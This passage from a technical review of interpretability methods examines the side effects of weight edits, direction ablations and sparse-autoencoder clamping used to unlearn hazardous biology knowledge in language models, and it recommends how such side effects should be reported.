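The opposite case comes from edits to weights, not activations. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, changed nine layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a pure transformer. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Shihab and colleagues deleted the largest 1% of these terms, which held 37.6% of the matrices' total squared size. As a control, they used random directions with the same strengths. They tested five reasoning benchmarks, including school mathematics and a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning:

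| Matrices edited | Average fall in reasoning scores | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 19.5 points | 0.10 |
| Values and attention output | 11.6 | 0.08 |
| MLP blocks | 15.3 | 0.14 |
| All of these | 27.4 | 0.22 |
| Random directions | 2.0 | 0.05 |

The largest edit barely changed the model's perplexity but lowered its score on the mathematics test GSM8K by 32.4 points.

A small drop in accuracy per step can greatly reduce the number of long problems a model solves. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. It then solves 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of such problems. If its accuracy per step falls to 95%, it solves only 36%. The loss at each of these steps rises by only about 0.04, and most tokens in a Wikipedia article don't require such a step.

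The errors Shihab and colleagues found fit this explanation. The share of answers in which the model attached a value to the wrong person or quantity rose from 12% to 33%. Editing only the queries and keys also lowered accuracy on a test of tracking references through a long text from 73.6% to 61.8%. Scores fell by only 3.5 points on a test of following instructions and 1.9 points on a common-sense test. The damage therefore extended beyond one kind of benchmark but was much smaller on some than on others.

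### Removing one direction from 19 models

An activation edit can be much more selective than skipping layers, but how much it harms fluency and general ability can still vary greatly between models. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. For example, Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the answer to "Is chess a sport?" and measured how much the model's answer to "Is chess mainly a hobby?" shifted.

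Averaging the difference between the residual stream after "Yes" and after "No" over many questions gives a direction for each layer. Armstrong ablated this direction at every token in a band of layers by setting the signal along it to its average over Wikipedia text, excluding the first token of each passage. In 19 instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow requests) with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, this left at most 14% of the first answer's influence, compared with at least 75% after ablating a random direction.

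The costs were very uneven. In 14 of the models, perplexity rose by less than 10%. The table gives the other five, and what happened when Armstrong repeated the ablation without editing the first token:

| Model | Perplexity multiplied by: all tokens edited | Perplexity multiplied by: first token spared | Change in MMLU, in points: all edited → spared | Single answers unchanged: all edited → spared |
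|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 15.40 | 1.101 | −23.2 → −1.7 | 83% → 94% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.86 | 1.003 | −1.3 → +0.7 | 72% → 60% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.81 | 1.002 | −0.3 → −0.3 | 93% → 95% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.44 | 1.013 | −1.5 → +1.3 | 66% → 66% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.15 | 1.003 | −0.8 → +1.3 | 30% → 91% |

When the ablation skipped the first token, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 models and by 10% in Gemma 2 27B. MMLU scores changed by between −3.5 and +1.3 points across all 19. Each test used 200 questions, so the largest drop was about seven answers. The ablation worked as well as before, again leaving at most 14% of the first answer's influence.

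Making the edit weaker or applying it to fewer layers did not prevent the loss of fluency. Armstrong tried several combinations of strength and layers on 17 of the models, still editing every token. For each model, he chose the least damaging setting that left no more than 20% of the influence. These settings still raised perplexity by 55% in Qwen3 32B and 61% in Qwen3 1.7B, and multiplied it by 3.9 in Gemma 2 27B.

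Removing the direction also changed the models' answers to yes-or-no questions, an effect that perplexity and MMLU did not show (last column of the table). Armstrong asked these questions on their own, with no earlier answer to influence the model. With the first token spared, Qwen3 1.7B still reversed 40% of its answers, although its perplexity rose by only 0.3% and its MMLU score improved slightly. Qwen3 4B reversed 34%. The direction evidently carries part of these models' general tendency to answer "yes" or "no", so removing it affects far more than consistency between answers.

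### Why the first token matters so much

The first token can attend only to itself. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that the attention layers therefore transform it the same way on every prompt, which pushes it towards the very large activations found at that position. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that every later token can attend to it. This makes it a convenient place for attention heads to direct attention that they don't need elsewhere.

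Editing the first token's activation can't remove the influence of the model's earlier answer, because the token comes before that answer and its activation is the same whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". Any damage from the edit is what Li and Janson call spoofing, because the edit inserts an abnormal value without deleting any relevant information. The replacement value is also a poor fit, since Armstrong calculated it from all the other tokens.

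An abnormal value at the first token can then affect every later position. Suppose a resting head gives the first token a score of 6 and three other tokens a score of 1 each. After softmax, the first token gets 98% of the attention. If the edit changes that token's key so that its score falls to 2, its share drops to 48%, and the head copies mostly from the other three tokens, which together had received only 2%. Even if the attention weights stay the same, the head may copy a different vector from the first token. The same error could occur in many heads and at many positions at once.

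Other evidence shows how much models depend on this position. To save memory, some systems let a model attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens leave the window, and how keeping four of them returns it to its previous level.

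Why the damage varies between models is less certain. Armstrong found that the best predictor was how closely the ablated direction lined up with the main direction of variation in ordinary text (a correlation of 0.73). The damage had almost no correlation with how far the edit moved the first token (0.01) or with the size of that token's activation (0.06).

Armstrong also tried sparing every token whose activation was more than ten times the median size. This worked less well than sparing the first token, and left Gemma's perplexity at 2.61 times its normal value. Unusually large activations are therefore not a reliable way to find the positions to spare.

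Researchers also disagree about what the first token does. Some think it gives heads a place to attend when nothing is relevant, while others think the model stores information there. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that heads attend to it because its activation becomes very large and nearly identical across inputs, not because of softmax. Armstrong's result is compatible with all three accounts. Recording the attention weights and the copied vectors before and after the edit would help show which step causes the damage.

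### Removing knowledge with negative clamps

Sparing one token works when the harm comes from a position unrelated to the target. Side effects are harder to avoid when the target is a subject such as biology, which overlaps with other knowledge.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in two small Gemma models. Their test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for such knowledge. They edited sparse autoencoder features with this rule:

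f′ = −c if f > 0, and f′ = f otherwise

The edit does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive, so it should not affect most unrelated text. One feature in layer 9 of the older model was active on text about evolution and natural selection. Its highest activation was 10.88 on the biology text and 2.6 on ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues clamped the feature to a series of values while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats.

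Clamping the feature to zero had no noticeable effect. The model still gave the right answer, A, a probability above 99%, probably because other parts of the activation carried enough information. Between clamp values of −10 and −15, A became less likely and C more likely, and by about −20 the model gave C a probability above 99%. Clamping this far added very little loss on web text. Clamping further increased the added loss by several orders of magnitude without changing the answer.

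With the clamp on, the model became confident in a wrong answer. This suggests that the clamp was steering the model as well as removing knowledge, since removal alone should have left it unsure. The effect also depended on the order of the four options, and the model answered wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orders.

In the newer model, Gemma 2 2B, they clamped several features at once. To choose them, they discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text and kept those most often active on the biology text. Clamping 10 features added less loss than clamping 20 or 50. To measure harm to other knowledge, they used 300 MMLU questions on US history, geography, computer science and human ageing that the unmodified model had answered correctly for every order of the answer options.

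One study compared clamping with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text and preserves them on ordinary text. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping harmed performance on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but increased loss on web text less.

As a control, Farrell and colleagues let the biology features trigger the clamp but applied it along the directions of random features. In Gemma 2 2B, the random directions caused much less forgetting and added more loss than the biology directions. In the older model, they worked as well as the biology directions, so the clamp may simply have disrupted that model whenever the biology features fired.

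### Conditional clamping

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tried to make the edit more selective. They noticed that many features have small positive activations even when irrelevant, so a threshold of zero triggers the clamp too often. Their first method raised the threshold slightly and clamped five biology features to −300. Their second method, the *refusal clamp*, used ten biology features only as a detector. If any of them exceeded 0.05, the clamp set a different feature, associated with refusing requests, to −500.

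| Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Biology features clamped | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The refusal clamp reduced accuracy on hazardous biology almost to the level of guessing, but it also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 3.6 points, more than a tenth of the model's normal margin over guessing. Khoriaty and colleagues combined forgetting and retention into a single score, which ranked the refusal clamp slightly above RMU (0.82 compared with 0.81). The combined score does not show that RMU did not harm performance on the unrelated subjects. Khoriaty and colleagues reported each method at the settings that performed best on these same tests, so the results may be worse on new questions.

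It is unclear why the refusal clamp works. Setting a refusal feature to a large negative value should make the model less likely to refuse, if anything. In a small test on open-ended biology questions, the clamped model and the RMU model both produced gibberish. The clamp may therefore work mainly by disrupting the model when it detects biology, and clamping a random feature to −500 would test this. Khoriaty and colleagues did not report the loss added, and we can't tell from a multiple-choice score whether a model has lost a fact or stopped producing sensible text.

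Later methods mainly either decide from the input when to intervene or use features to guide changes to the weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveys both approaches. The first, called gating, can also work without a sparse autoencoder. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that redirecting the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%.

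However, knowledge can remain in a model even when accuracy is low. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found that answers suppressed by feature clamping were still almost fully recoverable.

Negative values also cause problems in image-generation models. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested four methods that remove a concept by multiplying features by negative numbers. At typical strengths, between 45% and 100% of the edited activations fell outside their usual distribution, and the images contained visible artefacts. Although this result doesn't come from language models, it supports the concern that a strong negative clamp disrupts more than its target.

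### What a report on side effects should include

Researchers should report each kind of damage separately, because combined scores like those used for activation capping and conditional clamping can hide a loss. The following measurements would have caught the failures described here:

| Measurement | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Loss on text that people wrote, with the first token edited and with it spared | Perplexity rose 15-fold in Gemma 2 27B, mostly because of one token |
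| Judge ratings and type-token ratio for the model's own text | The repeated phrase about carrots had the lowest perplexity |
| Open-ended answers on the subject removed | Conditional clamping produced gibberish that multiple-choice scores could not reveal |
| Problems that take many steps | Weight edits lowered reasoning scores by 27.4 points but raised perplexity by only 0.22 |
| Benchmark scores for each subject, next to the score for guessing | The damaged hybrid models had similar scores but very different perplexities |
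| Multiple-choice questions with the options in several orders | The clamp on the evolution feature changed the answer in only 19 of 24 orders |
| Other questions in the same format as the ablated task | Qwen3 1.7B reversed 40% of its single yes-or-no answers |
| Several random ablations of the same size, with each result listed | One trial that included the first layer dominated the average for the hybrid model |
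| Side effects at the strength that removes the behaviour | Setting the evolution feature to zero was harmless, but it also removed no knowledge |
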